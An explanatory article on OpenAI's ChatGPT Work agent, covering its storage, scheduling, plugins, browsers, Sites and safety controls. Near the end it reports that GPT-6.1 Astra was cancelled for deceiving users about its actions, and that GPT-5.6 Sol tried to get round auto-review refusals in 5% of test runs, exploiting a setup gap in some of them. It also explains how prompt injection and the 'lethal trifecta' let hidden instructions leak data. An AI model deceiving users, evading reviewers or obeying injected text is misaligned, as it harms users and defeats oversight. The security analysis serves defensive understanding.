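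The record keeps growing even with caching, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. The default for GPT-6.1 Sol in ChatGPT Work is 500,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. When a conversation in Codex passes a set limit, the harness compacts it by replacing the record with a much shorter version. This version includes an encrypted item that preserves some of the model's understanding of the original.

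Compaction shortens the record of a task so that the task can continue beyond the context window, but it can lose details. The agent might read in its first hour that Acme's prices are confidential, and no longer have that remark in its record when it builds the last slide. Compaction does not shorten the files in the task's folder, and the agent can reopen them, so on a long job it is safer to put important requirements in a file than to mention them once in the conversation.

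### Cloud mode and local mode

ChatGPT Work can run on a computer hosted by OpenAI (cloud mode) or on the user's machine (local mode). It always runs in the cloud on the web and on phones, but users can choose either mode in the desktop app.

In local mode, the agent can open folders and operate apps on the user's computer, with permission. Shlok described it as essentially Codex without the parts of the interface that would put off people who don't write code. In cloud mode, the agent cannot directly open files on the user's computer, so the account manager would have to upload the Acme files or connect the service that stores them. But a cloud task can continue after the manager shuts their laptop.

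In local mode, commands run on the user's machine, but Codex sends its prompts, including whatever the agent has read, to a model over the internet. OpenAI also warns that it may store messages and task context in the cloud "even when work runs locally". A company therefore cannot rely on local mode to keep a document away from OpenAI's servers.

The day after the launch, OpenAI said that cloud conversations did not appear in the desktop version of Work, and that desktop conversations and local files stayed on the computer (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison called this explanation an unsuccessful attempt to clarify the product. Cloud conversations now appear on the web, on phones and in the desktop app, and the user can continue them on any of these.

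Local conversations are still more restricted. When Shlok tested the agent, they did not appear on the web or on phones, and he found no way to move a local task to the cloud. On its current help page, OpenAI promises syncing only for cloud conversations. As a partial workaround, a feature called Remote lets people use a phone to start, review and approve tasks on a connected computer, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Training*. The work still happens on that computer, which has to stay on.

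Employers can allow either mode without the other. If an employer allows only local mode, staff can use the agent in the desktop app but cannot start tasks from the web or a phone.

ChatGPT Work may merge with Chat by the end of 2026. Shlok reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had confirmed that it would. Users must still choose between the two, according to the current help page, although the desktop app now lists both kinds of conversation together.

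### The cloud computer

OpenAI suggests using Chat for answers and short drafts, and Work for tasks with a clear outcome. In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, Willison (2026) found this advice almost useless because he had been using Chat for both, so he looked for features that only Work had. Several of the most important came from the computer behind cloud mode, which he and Shlok examined separately in the summer of 2026.

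Shlok found that each task ran on a virtual machine isolated from others on the same hardware. On the Pro plan, the machine had 8 processors, 20 GB of memory and a 64 GB disk. On Plus, it had 14 GB of memory. This is roughly the capacity of a good laptop, and more than enough to merge spreadsheets or build slides. The agent's web browser ran on a separate service.

These figures come from an outside tester, and OpenAI may have changed the machines since. OpenAI's current help page describes cloud mode but doesn't give the size of the computer.

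The machine is temporary, but OpenAI saves the workspace and restores it on another machine when the user returns. Each task has its own folder, in which the agent can install software, write programs and keep databases. By 30 August, Willison had 171 of these folders. In Chat, by comparison, every conversation started with an empty file system and had no access to another conversation's files.

Willison also found that all his running Work sessions shared the same storage. When one session edited a file, the change appeared immediately in the others, but programs running in one session were not available to another. Shlok observed that the agent did not look through other tasks' folders unless he told it to, but could then find and change files in them. The folders therefore organize each task's files but do not securely separate them, so a badly worded instruction in one task could damage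 another task's files.

Willison was most excited that the agent's code could access the internet. In Chat, OpenAI blocked programs from contacting websites or installing extra software. In Work, the agent could download a program, install what it needed and use it to exchange data with other services. Users could restrict access to a list of approved sites, but the default appeared to allow all sites. The equivalent feature in Anthropic's Claude allowed only a very short list of sites. For the Acme deck, the agent could write a program that downloads exchange rates and converts each month's sales, even if no one had built a connection for that purpose.

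California State University, Chico's guide *ChatGPT Work* also lists internet access for code, as well as files that persist between sessions. This supports the general description but not the exact specifications. In managed workspaces, administrators control network access separately, so an employee's agent may be more restricted than Willison's.

### Memory and files

OpenAI chose a design in which ChatGPT manages most of what passes from one task to the next. This is more controlled than letting an agent keep all its memory on a permanent computer. OpenClaw, for example, can write notes to files that its later tasks load automatically.

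Each new task starts with a summary of recent tasks and files. One that Shlok published gave the date and title of a task, a sentence on what he had asked for, and the name of the attached file. From this, the agent can tell that an earlier Acme plan exists, but not what it said. To find the plan's contents, the agent uses a tool called Personal Context, which searches past Chat and Work conversations and returns relevant excerpts. The full transcripts are not on the agent's computer.

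ChatGPT also keeps a profile of the user, built in the background from past conversations. ChatGPT Work receives this profile at the start of a task and can use it, for instance to write in the manager's preferred style, but cannot change it. A correction made during one task may therefore not carry over to the next unless ChatGPT later adds it to the profile.

Mac users on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans can give the agent more context through Computer History, a feature OpenAI introduced in August. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), it records what users do in the apps and websites they select, but does not take screenshots or record sound. It is off by default, and users can inspect and delete its entries.

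The central file store that Shlok examined was the Library. ChatGPT saved the user's uploads there automatically, and saved the agent's own files when the user asked or the agent judged them worth keeping. The Library was not part of the agent's computer, so the agent could read and organise it only through special tools.

This separation caused a fault. When a user uploaded a file to a task, ChatGPT saved one copy in the Library and another in the task's folder, but Shlok found that it did not sync them. Suppose the account manager uploads a price list for the Acme deck on Monday, then uses a different task to update the list in the Library on Wednesday. If the manager returns to the first task on Friday and asks for a slide on prices, the agent reads the copy in the first task's folder and uses Monday's prices.

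The mistake is easy to miss because the slide will look correct and match the file the agent used. The manager can avoid it by telling the agent to fetch the current version from the Library before it continues. OpenAI did not mention a fix in its release notes from August to November.

According to those notes, OpenAI began letting users open files from Google Drive, Box, Dropbox and SharePoint through the Library in August and September, without uploading them again. This should reduce duplicates, although OpenAI did not say whether an agent that resumes a task always rereads the original. On 29 September it introduced Space, a shared area for documents, slides and files that replaces the Library for people who have access. Plus subscribers began to receive Space on 20 November.

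Projects provide context for a group of related tasks. A project for Acme could hold the client's files, a standing instruction to use British spelling, and every conversation about the account. When the manager starts a task in the project, the agent receives the instructions, summaries of relevant conversations, and its own copies of the files.

When OpenAI updated the feature in August, ChatGPT Work was not available in projects with an optional setting that prevents ChatGPT from using memories from outside the project. Shared projects always used this setting, so colleagues could chat in a shared project but could not start a Work task there.

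Shlok suggested that OpenAI chose this design because it reuses systems that already served about a billion people, lets OpenAI control sharing and file versions, and is safer than giving an agent unrestricted access to one place that holds every file, conversation and memory. But users have to understand several kinds of storage to know which version of a file the agent will read.

### Scheduled Tasks

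Scheduled Tasks also let the agent start work later without the account manager typing a new request. OpenAI introduced them in January 2025 for reminders and similar jobs. In ChatGPT Work, each run can use the agent's tools and connected apps.

A task can run once or repeatedly. The user can set an exact time, such as 8 a.m. on Monday, or a loose window, such as "in the morning". The agent can also watch for a condition, for example a competitor changing its prices.

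Tasks that watched for a condition originally checked for it at intervals. CMOtech US, a marketing news site, reported in June that these tasks could search the web and connected apps, remember what earlier runs had found, and stop when they met an end condition. They could run at most once an hour, so the agent might not see an urgent message for nearly an hour.

On 25 August, OpenAI added tasks that start when an event occurs in another app. The first supported events were a new Gmail message, a new message in a Slack channel, and activity on a proposed code change in GitHub. The account manager could then have the agent draft new slides whenever Acme sends feedback. Someone has to add ChatGPT to each Slack channel it should monitor.

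Scheduled runs also differ in how much earlier work the agent can see. A standalone task starts a new conversation from a saved prompt each time. This suits a daily briefing, because each one can be written without the last. A task can also resume an existing conversation through what OpenAI calls a heartbeat, which gives the agent access to its earlier work. A heartbeat is better for the Acme deck, since the agent needs to know what it has already changed. When Shlok tested them, heartbeats worked in the desktop app but were not available in Work on the web.

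According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, people on the Free and Go plans can have 3 active tasks at a time. The limit is 5 on Plus, 10 on Business and Edu, and 15 on Pro and Enterprise. Free users can run a recurring task at most once a day, and only within a loose time window.

An unattended task pauses when it reaches an action that needs approval and waits until the user reviews it. A 6 a.m. run might prepare the slides, then wait for hours before sending them. ChatGPT may also pause a task after inactivity, and a task can fail if an app's connection has expired. OpenAI advises users to check the Scheduled page for these problems when a task stops responding.

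Users can share a scheduled task, but the recipient gets only a separate copy of its instructions, not the sender's conversations, files or memories. The recipient also has to connect their own apps. A task that runs only on the sender's computer cannot be scheduled from a shared link.

### Suggested tasks and Dots

ChatGPT Work can suggest tasks based on the user's conversations and connected apps, so the user doesn't have to think of every task to schedule. For example, it offered to prepare Shlok for a call in his calendar. When he selected the offer, a prompt appeared that already drew on his calendar, email and interests, and the agent produced a briefing he had not realised he needed. He also saw similar suggestions on the Scheduled page, including a weekly summary of news about his football club.

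Shlok had to accept these suggestions before the agent acted on them. He wrote that a truly proactive agent would complete such tasks without waiting for him, and he expected one to arrive soon.

OpenAI introduced Dots at its DevDay conference on 29 September. A dot is a personal agent inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do without asking. Each dot has its own cloud computer. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) compared Dots with OpenClaw, Grok Bots and Meta's Muse, which also keep their context and continue working over time.

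Unlike a scheduled task, a dot can take on a continuing responsibility and look for things to do within it. In an example from Keverenge (2026), *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, a dot watches an internet bill and can report a price increase and look for a better deal. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot noticing that a television its user recently bought has become $300 cheaper. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy, but starts a refund request only after the user approves.

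An early test suggests that Dots can also handle office work. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, connected a dot to his work. It turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy, and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also found his lease, checked budget documents and researched city websites to help complete an insurance form. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarised his account, reported that Dots had impressed him more than any other personal agent he had tried, though his testing was limited. His experience is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how often a dot makes mistakes on these tasks.

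Dots were at first available mainly to subscribers on Pro (from $100 a month) and Business Premium. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Altman said that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help OpenAI learn how people used it. An always-on agent can use computing power even when its user is not asking for anything.

OpenAI reduced the cost by changing the models behind the agents. At launch, Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's executives stressed this because the company had just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had regularly deceived users about what it had done. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in November OpenAI began sending some tasks to cheaper models, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra. The company said that GPT-6.2 Sol cost about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Because some tasks now run on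 other models, the assurance about Astra at launch no longer covers everything a dot does.

On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan at no extra cost. It also made them available in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, which it had excluded at launch, and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers. In the US, Plus subscribers can let a dot make purchases they approve. OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address so people can copy it into an email conversation.

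## How the agent uses apps, websites and computers

ChatGPT Work can use other companies' software through a plugin, through a web browser, or by operating the programs on the user's computer. The agent normally chooses the method itself and may combine several in one task. OpenAI recommends a plugin whenever one can do the job. A plugin lets the agent exchange data with a service directly, without navigating a screen.

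### Plugins and skills

A plugin is an installable package. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, it can include:

- apps, which connect the agent to the user's account with a service such as Slack or Salesforce
- skills, which are instructions for carrying out a particular task
- app templates, which an administrator may have to configure before staff can use the app
- extensions, which add features to ChatGPT's interface, such as forms or a full-screen view of an app

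Some plugins contain a single skill and connect to nothing, while the Sales plugin that Shlok examined had 20 skills and worked with 29 apps. Some of the agent's basic abilities, including making spreadsheets and operating desktop programs, also come as plugins.

Willison described a skill as just a folder with a text file and, optionally, scripts and other resources. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. Willison thought other companies could easily adopt it, and OpenAI did so later that year.

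Users can create a skill without writing the file themselves. OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* recommends doing a task once, correcting the result, and then asking the agent to save the method. In its example, the agent prepares a meeting brief from a calendar event and a related email. The saved skill tells it to use the same five headings each time, link to both sources, and point out missing details instead of guessing. This should make the briefs more consistent, but a model still has to interpret the skill's text, so someone needs to check that the agent followed it.

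OpenAI has tried several formats for connecting ChatGPT to other services. It introduced an earlier kind of plugin in March 2023, custom GPTs with "actions" that November, connectors in June 2025 and apps later that year. When it launched ChatGPT Work, it packaged the existing apps as plugins and turned the app directory into a plugin directory. On 26 October 2026 it stopped some Enterprise customers from creating new custom GPTs. They may be able to move the instructions from their old GPTs into a plugin, but they have to set up some parts again.

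### The Model Context Protocol

Most of the apps inside plugins use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. It sets out how a service offers tools to an AI system and how the system uses them. The service runs a program called an MCP server, which lists its tools and describes each one and the information it requires. One tool might search messages, for example, and another might create a draft. The harness gives these descriptions to the model and passes the model's requests to the server.

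MCP saves developers work because it is a shared standard. If five AI products each needed their own connection to 1,000 services, developers would have to build 5,000 connections. With MCP, each service needs one server and each AI product needs one program that connects to servers, for a total of 1,005 pieces of software. Coworker, a company that sells AI software to businesses, notes that the same server can work with ChatGPT, Claude and the coding tool Cursor. Sharing servers makes it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to gain a lasting advantage from the number of services it supports.

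Suppose the account manager preparing the Acme slides also has to apologise to the client for a late delivery. The manager asks the agent to find the Slack thread about it and draft an email. In simplified form, the agent would do the following:

1. The model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes a call to Slack's search tool with the words "Acme late delivery".
2. The harness sends the call to the MCP server for Slack. The server searches the messages that the manager has permission to read and returns the matches as text.
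3. The model chooses the most relevant match and calls another tool to get the whole thread. It learns that a missing customs form held up the delivery for four days.
4. The model writes an apology and calls Gmail's drafting tool with the recipient, the subject and the text.
5. The server for Gmail confirms that it has saved the draft. The agent tells the manager, who can correct the email before sending it.

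Each request is short, and the results arrive as text. The agent does not have to open a window, find a search box or read a date from an image, which makes this route fast and fairly reliable.

However, the agent can only do what the tools allow. If Slack's server had no tool for reading a whole thread, the agent would have to work from the search results, even though a person could open the thread. The search can also miss relevant messages. For example, a search for "Acme late delivery" would not find a discussion in which the manager's colleagues referred to the delivery only by its order number.

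A task can also fail because the user connected the wrong account or an administrator disabled the app or the action. Installing a plugin does not give the agent access to anything the user's account cannot open. Some plugins work only in the desktop app, so a task that succeeds there may fail on a phone.

### Finding the right plugin

By early August, the directory held more than 1,000 plugins, but the agent was poor at finding them. Shlok reported that it readily used plugins he had installed but never suggested one he hadn't. When he asked it to search for flights and hotels, it searched the web instead of using any of the several travel plugins in the directory. It did not offer Expedia's plugin even when he mentioned Expedia.

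A travel plugin might have used fewer tokens, found better results and let Shlok book the trip. OpenAI promised at launch that ChatGPT could suggest relevant plugins during a conversation, but it did not do so in his tests. The company may have fixed the problem since, as its current help page also mentions suggested plugins. Instead of waiting for a suggestion, users can search the plugin directory before they start an unfamiliar task, or type @ and a plugin's name to tell the agent which one to use.

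Better plugin suggestions would create a commercial problem, because OpenAI would have to decide which plugin the agent recommends when several travel companies can book the same hotel. OpenAI gives some plugins a "Verified" badge after reviewing their quality, reliability and usefulness. The badge may help users choose, but OpenAI says it does not replace a company's own privacy and security checks.

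People who can't find a suitable plugin can ask the agent to build one. OpenAI's example plugin collects progress reports from Slack and the project tracker Linear, then drafts a weekly update from a template. Someone also has to provide an MCP server if the plugin needs a service that has no existing app.

### The hosted browser

Many websites have no plugin, so in cloud mode the agent can use a Chrome browser that OpenAI runs separately from the agent's cloud computer. The agent controls the browser through tool calls, much as it controls Slack. These calls can open a page, click a button, fill in a form or take a screenshot, and they return the page's contents or an image. The agent can also move files between the browser and its cloud computer, for example to download a bank statement and analyse it.

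The agent can run code inside a web page instead of clicking through it. When Willison asked it to extract the headings from his blog, it wrote and ran a short JavaScript program that returned the text and level of every heading. This is more exact than reading headings from a picture, and it works equally well however many headings the page has.

Even a simple request can take a while. In an example from Willison's newsletter, the agent took 1 minute and 18 seconds to open one website and return a screenshot. A person could do this in a few seconds, so the browser is most useful for longer jobs that the user can leave running.

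OpenAI at first intended the browser only for public pages. In the July version of its help page, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it told users that a task would stop if a site required a login or payment. But a few weeks after the launch, Shlok took control of the browser himself and signed in to Google. He also switched Wikipedia to dark mode, and a new task kept both that setting and the Google login.

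On 25 August, OpenAI added a dedicated way to sign in to websites, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. When the agent reaches a login page, it pauses while a separate model checks the page for phishing. The user then enters the password, and a security code if the site requires one, in a secure form that sends them straight to the browser. OpenAI states in the current version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* that the agent's model cannot see the username or password and that ChatGPT does not store them.

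The browser stores cookies, the small files by which a website recognises someone who has already signed in. The agent can therefore use the account in later tasks without the user entering the password again, until the session expires or the user deletes the cookies. This is convenient for a report that the agent prepares every week, but it also means the agent can keep its access to an account long after the task for which the user signed in.

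If the agent gets stuck, the user can take over the browser from a phone or computer and then hand it back. Shlok could also replay a record of the pages the agent had visited, which makes it easier to see where a task went wrong.

### Why websites turn the agent away

Some tasks that fail in the hosted browser work on a laptop. In Shlok's tests, Amazon's American site rejected the hosted browser as an unsupported "session or client", and Google Photos repeatedly timed out when he asked the agent to copy a shared album. Both tasks succeeded in local mode. Shlok attributed the difference to where the browser runs, since websites can treat a visitor from a data centre differently from someone at home. Two examples are too few to estimate a failure rate, but both sites are widely used.

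MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, an independent test of the new sign-in feature, also reported mixed results. The reviewer could not get it to work at all in Safari on a Mac. Some websites blocked the login. On others, the agent asked the reviewer to take over, but the browser had frozen or the login form did not appear.

The feature worked better on the reviewer's iPhone. The agent signed in to a site with a simple password form and answered questions about its data. On Apple's site for affiliate links, the reviewer had to take over and solve several CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated programs) before the agent collected and analysed the figures. Both logins carried over to the Mac. The reviewer liked having an agent gather this kind of data but found getting past the login screen too frustrating.

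OpenAI has told the agent not to force its way into websites. It may try a CAPTCHA if the user agrees, but it must not keep retrying or disguise its browser. OpenAI instead helps websites recognise the agent. The browser adds a cryptographic signature to its requests so that a website can verify that they come from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*.

If a site blocks the agent by mistake, its operator can use the signature to add the agent to a list of approved visitors. A company that doesn't want AI agents on its site can use the same signature to identify ChatGPT and block it.

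The hosted browser has also replaced ChatGPT agent, an older product. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company has withdrawn that product and now directs its users to ChatGPT Work.

### Browsers on the user's computer

The desktop app offers two other browsers. One is inside the app and keeps its own cookies, so the user has to sign in to each site again. The other is the user's own Chrome browser, which the agent can control through an extension. OpenAI recommends Chrome for tasks that need the user's existing logins, open tabs or extensions. For example, an account manager who is signed in to the company's sales dashboard in Chrome could ask the agent to compare this week's figures with last week's.

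In the app's own browser, some websites can also give the agent tools to use instead of clicking and typing. This feature relies on WebMCP, a proposed web standard, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. For example, a shop could provide a tool for changing a basket, and the agent would send the product and quantity without having to find the right button.

WebMCP gives an ordinary web page some of the advantages of a plugin without the user having to install anything. But each website has to create its own tools, which are available only while the page is open. They also don't work in the Chrome extension, so for now the agent can use this shortcut only occasionally.

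### Operating desktop programs

For programs with neither a plugin nor a web version, the agent can use OpenAI's Computer Use feature, which lets it see the screen and control the mouse and keyboard. This feature is available in local mode.

OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the basic cycle. Suppose the model has to get figures from Acme's invoices, which are in an old accounting program. The model receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a click at a certain point. The harness performs the click, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, which can check whether the list of invoices has opened. The model might next type "Acme", press Enter and scroll down. The cycle continues until the model has the figures or needs help.

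Working from screenshots takes longer than using a direct connection. If Acme has 40 invoices, an MCP server could return all of them in one reply. If the accounting program shows 12 rows at a time, the agent needs at least four screenshots to read the list, plus the ones it took to find the list. The model has to process each screenshot before it can choose its next action.

The agent also has more ways to make a mistake. It may misread a digit, click the wrong row, or be blocked by a pop-up window covering the button it needs. Accuracy depends partly on image quality, and OpenAI advises developers to send screenshots at full resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels. If a developer halves an image's width and height to save tokens, the software must double the model's coordinates before clicking, so (400, 300) in the smaller image becomes (800, 600) on the real screen.

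Anthropic's agent has similar limitations. Anthropic warns that working through the screen is slower than using a direct connection and that complex tasks sometimes need a second try.

OpenAI's earlier developer tool allowed the model one action per turn. The current one allows several, so the model can click a box, type a name and press Enter before it needs another screenshot. The model can also write a short script to control a program. In a newer example from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra uses Python to move the mouse, type and inspect the screen.

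A script suits repetitive tasks, such as opening all 40 invoices in turn, but it works only as long as the program behaves as expected. If a warning appears after the third invoice, a script that doesn't check the screen between steps may click in the wrong place for the remaining 37.

OpenAI therefore recommends Computer Use mainly for tasks that other methods cannot handle. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide to the Codex version, suggests using it to change a setting that exists only in a menu, read data that no plugin can reach, or work across several programs. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives the example of finding which categories are over budget in a spreadsheet in Apple's Numbers program.

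On a Mac, the user has to give ChatGPT permission to record the screen and control other programs. In the Codex version, the agent still cannot operate command-line programs or Codex itself, because it could use them to get around its security rules. It also cannot log in as the computer's administrator or approve a security prompt, so a task that requires installing new software may stop until the user returns.

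Users can get advice about something on their screen without handing over control. On a Mac, pressing both Command keys attaches an image of the front window to the chat, along with any text the program makes available.

### Documents, spreadsheets and slides

ChatGPT Work can create new documents, spreadsheets and slides, and it can edit files where a team already keeps them. In one of OpenAI's launch examples, the agent builds a project tracker in Google Sheets with tasks and timelines. The desktop app's browser can open Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 files, so the user can watch the agent work on a document and correct it there.

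An editable file is easier to fix than a finished image or a block of text in a chat. If one sales figure in the Acme spreadsheet is wrong, the manager can change it without asking the agent to start again. The totals are still worth checking, because they will update only if the agent calculated them with formulas rather than entering them as plain numbers.

The agent can also produce more specialised files. When Willison needed maps of the boundaries of two local government bodies in California, he asked ChatGPT Work for each boundary. It found government data files, extracted the relevant parts and combined them into a format that mapping software can read.

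### Sites

The agent can also turn its work into a website or a small web app, which OpenAI calls a Site. A Site is more useful than a document when people need to search the material, enter information or return for updates, though a document is usually enough for something they will read once. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Work. A More Capable ChatGPT for Education* suggests using both for a university's programme review. A briefing document would present the findings, and an internal Site would show the evidence, upcoming deadlines and the person responsible for each open question.

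Willison used the feature to make a guide to the "pelican in her piety", a medieval Christian image of a pelican feeding her young with her own blood, which appears in many churches. In one sentence, he asked the agent to find all the examples in London, put them into a JSON file (a text format that programs can easily read) and build a Site about them.

The agent produced an illustrated census of 28 places. The home page has a photograph of a carved altar screen at St Mary Abchurch, with the photographer's name and the licence terms. Visitors can browse four collections, read about the method or download the data. The Site also lists three leads that still need checking and two pelicans that no longer survive.

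Willison could publish this without writing a program or renting a server. Sites run on Cloudflare Workers, a service that hosts web programs. They can also use Cloudflare's database and file storage, so they can save what visitors enter.

The downloadable data makes the census easier to check. A historian could compare the 28 entries with a church guide, or a programmer could map them. But the list may omit some pelicans, such as any that appear only in printed guidebooks.

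According to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, the agent first creates a private preview of a Site, which the user can review and ask to change before publishing. Publishing gives the Site a web address, but at first only its owner and any workspace administrators can open it. The owner can then share it with particular people, everyone in the workspace or, if the settings allow, anyone on the internet.

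Each Site's database can hold up to 10 GB. Sites that store data need more care because users can restore an earlier version after a bad update, but this brings back only the old code and does not undo changes to the database. For example, if an update to a project tracker deletes everyone's deadlines, restoring the previous version will not recover them. A failed update can also change the database even though the new version never appears online.

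A Site inside a company can use the apps that each visitor has connected to ChatGPT. Two employees could open the same dashboard and see different tasks, because each sees only what their own account allows. The Site cannot use this access when nobody is visiting, so a scheduled overnight update needs another source for its data, such as the Site's own database.

OpenAI prohibits some uses of Sites, including processing protected health information and targeting children under 13. A Site can take payments only through an outside payment company, and its owner is responsible for deliveries, refunds and taxes.

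A Site can also host an MCP server. For example, the account manager could build a searchable collection of past client presentations and package its tools as a plugin for colleagues. The colleagues could then ask ChatGPT to find a suitable slide without opening the Site, as long as the manager had given them access to it.

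## Permissions, automatic review and security tests

ChatGPT Work can send email, change shared files and make purchases. Users can refuse it access or withhold approval, and employers can switch off whole groups of actions. OpenAI also trains the model to ask before taking certain steps and uses a second model to review some actions before they happen.

### The user's choices

Users choose what the agent can reach, when it should check in and which actions need their approval, according to OpenAI. In cloud mode, they can also limit the agent's code to approved websites instead of giving it open internet access.

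Restricting access is the most dependable of these controls because it does not rely on anyone's judgement during the task. If the account manager in the earlier examples connects only Slack and a folder of presentations, neither a mistake nor an attack can expose the mailbox. Access tends to build up because a plugin stays connected after the task that needed it and the hosted browser can stay signed in to a website, so it is worth removing old connections from time to time.

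How well approval works as a safeguard depends on how carefully the person reads each request. A manager might check an email's recipient without opening the attachment. Someone who has approved forty harmless requests that week may not look closely at the next one.

### The confirmation policy

A confirmation policy sets out when the agent must stop and ask for confirmation, for example before making a purchase or sending certain kinds of message. OpenAI includes it in the instructions the model receives at the start of a task. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety tests of these models, explains that OpenAI sets a policy for high-risk actions and that developers who use the models in their own software can add their own. OpenAI can revise its own policy quickly if it finds a problem.

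The policy is text, so it works only if the model follows it. OpenAI tested this on tasks in which the model operates a computer. Sol scored 0.98 on financial transactions, 0.99 on high-stakes messages and 0.93 on other confirmations. GPT-5.5 had scored 1.00, 0.98 and 0.94, so the newer model was no more reliable overall. If the score is the share of cases the model handled correctly, 0.93 means about one error in 14 cases.

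OpenAI also tests for the opposite fault, where an agent asks for permission even though the task is clear and no rule requires it to ask. This is less dangerous, but it can delay a scheduled task for hours and gives users more requests to approve without reading.

### Auto-review

With auto-review, a second model checks an important action before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how this works in Codex. The agent runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted area where they can do little harm. When certain commands need to run outside the sandbox, the second model assesses whether they are safe. If it classifies a command as unsafe, the harness blocks the command and sends the agent the verdict, with an instruction not to attempt anything substantially similar.

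OpenAI said at launch that auto-review in ChatGPT Work covers important actions involving connected tools and APIs, and helps prevent the agent from sharing sensitive information without authorisation. A separate reviewer is useful because an agent that has worked towards a goal for an hour may have interpreted its instructions more and more loosely. The reviewer can still misjudge an action, especially if a file looks harmless or the user's request was vague.

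OpenAI used simulated office work to test whether a blocked agent gives up, looks for a safer way to do the task, or tries to get round the block. Each run started just after auto-review had refused an action. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs. In those attempts, it nearly always retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of all runs it exploited a gap that the testers had left in the setup. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did not try to get round the refusal in any run.

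That test measures how an agent responds to a refusal but not how often the reviewer lets a harmful action through, which matters more to a company that relies on auto-review to keep its files private.

### What administrators can restrict

Administrators on the Enterprise and Edu plans can set limits for everyone in their organisation. For tasks in the cloud, they choose which plugins staff can use, whether the agent can browse, and which parts of the internet it can contact. They can also restrict sensitive actions in a connected service, for example by letting the agent read customer records but not change them. On the desktop, ChatGPT Work uses the controls OpenAI built for Codex, which cover local files, apps, browsers and network access.

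Administrators assign these permissions through roles. According to OpenAI's setup guide for Enterprise customers, every employee starts with a default role, and custom roles can give particular people or groups different access. For instance, a company could limit most staff to local mode and give cloud mode to a small test group. Permissions can add up when an employee has several roles, so administrators need to check the combined result.

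Teams with especially sensitive data can use Lockdown Mode, which further restricts search, browsing and other network functions. Companies can also allow access only from approved network addresses, such as those of their offices.

The Compliance API gives a company records of its employees' ChatGPT Work conversations and the agent's actions. The company can use these records in an audit or legal case, or pass them to software that looks for data leaks.

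Because OpenAI keeps adding features, it advises administrators to recheck these settings regularly, including which apps can change data or act outside the company. People with personal subscriptions have no administrator and have to make these decisions themselves.

### Sending a file outside the company

Suppose the account manager asks the agent to email the Acme slides and the sales spreadsheet to a consultant at another firm. In simplified form, the request passes through these checks:

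1. The administrator's settings determine whether the agent can use Gmail and whether it can send messages. If the administrator has turned sending off, the agent cannot send the email.
2. The manager's own access sets the next limit. The agent can attach only files that the manager can open and has made available to it.
3. The model applies the confirmation policy. An email that sends company figures to an outsider should need approval, so the agent pauses and asks the manager.
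4. If the manager approves, the model requests the send action. Auto-review can examine the request before it reaches Gmail and block it.
5. Gmail sends the email. In a managed workspace, the company can later find the action in its compliance records.

The spreadsheet may still contain something nobody meant to send, such as a second sheet with other clients' prices. The access settings will not detect it, the manager may not open the attachment, and the reviewing model may see only an ordinary email that the manager has approved.

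A program on the agent's cloud computer could also upload a file to a website. The rules for Gmail don't apply to such an upload, so the company depends on its network settings and on auto-review.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that hides hostile instructions in material an agent reads, to make the agent act against its user. The instructions may be in an email, a web page, an uploaded file or a reply from a connected app. The attack can work because a language model receives its user's request and the material it has to process as text in the same prompt. The harness labels each item's source, and OpenAI trains the model to give outside material less authority. But the attack can still work if the model even once treats a sentence in a supplier's email, for example, as an order from its user.

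Willison has long argued that an agent is exposed when it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send out the private data.

ChatGPT Work can easily have all three. A connected mailbox holds private data, and anyone who knows the address can add text to it by emailing it. The agent can send data out by email, through its browser or from the code it runs, so the open internet access that Willison found so useful is also a risk.

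Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but each is useful. An agent that researches competitors on the web can often do without the company's files, and an agent that analyses payroll may not need the internet. The account manager's agent is harder to restrict, because it has to read Acme's emails, use internal figures and send a reply.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a comparable office product, has already had this weakness. A flaw called EchoLeak let hidden instructions extract data without the user doing anything (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). An approval step cannot prevent such a leak if the data can leave without triggering it.

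OpenAI's launch post did not explain how a Work session would withstand such an attack. It covered the general controls and included one sentence on auto-review. OpenAI has since published more about its defences, mostly in the system cards. It trains its models against simulated attacks, requires confirmation for risky actions and reviews some of them automatically. When it released GPT-6 Astra, it also began to monitor every task in which outside customers' agents use tools with that model, checking for signs of misbehaviour by the agent.

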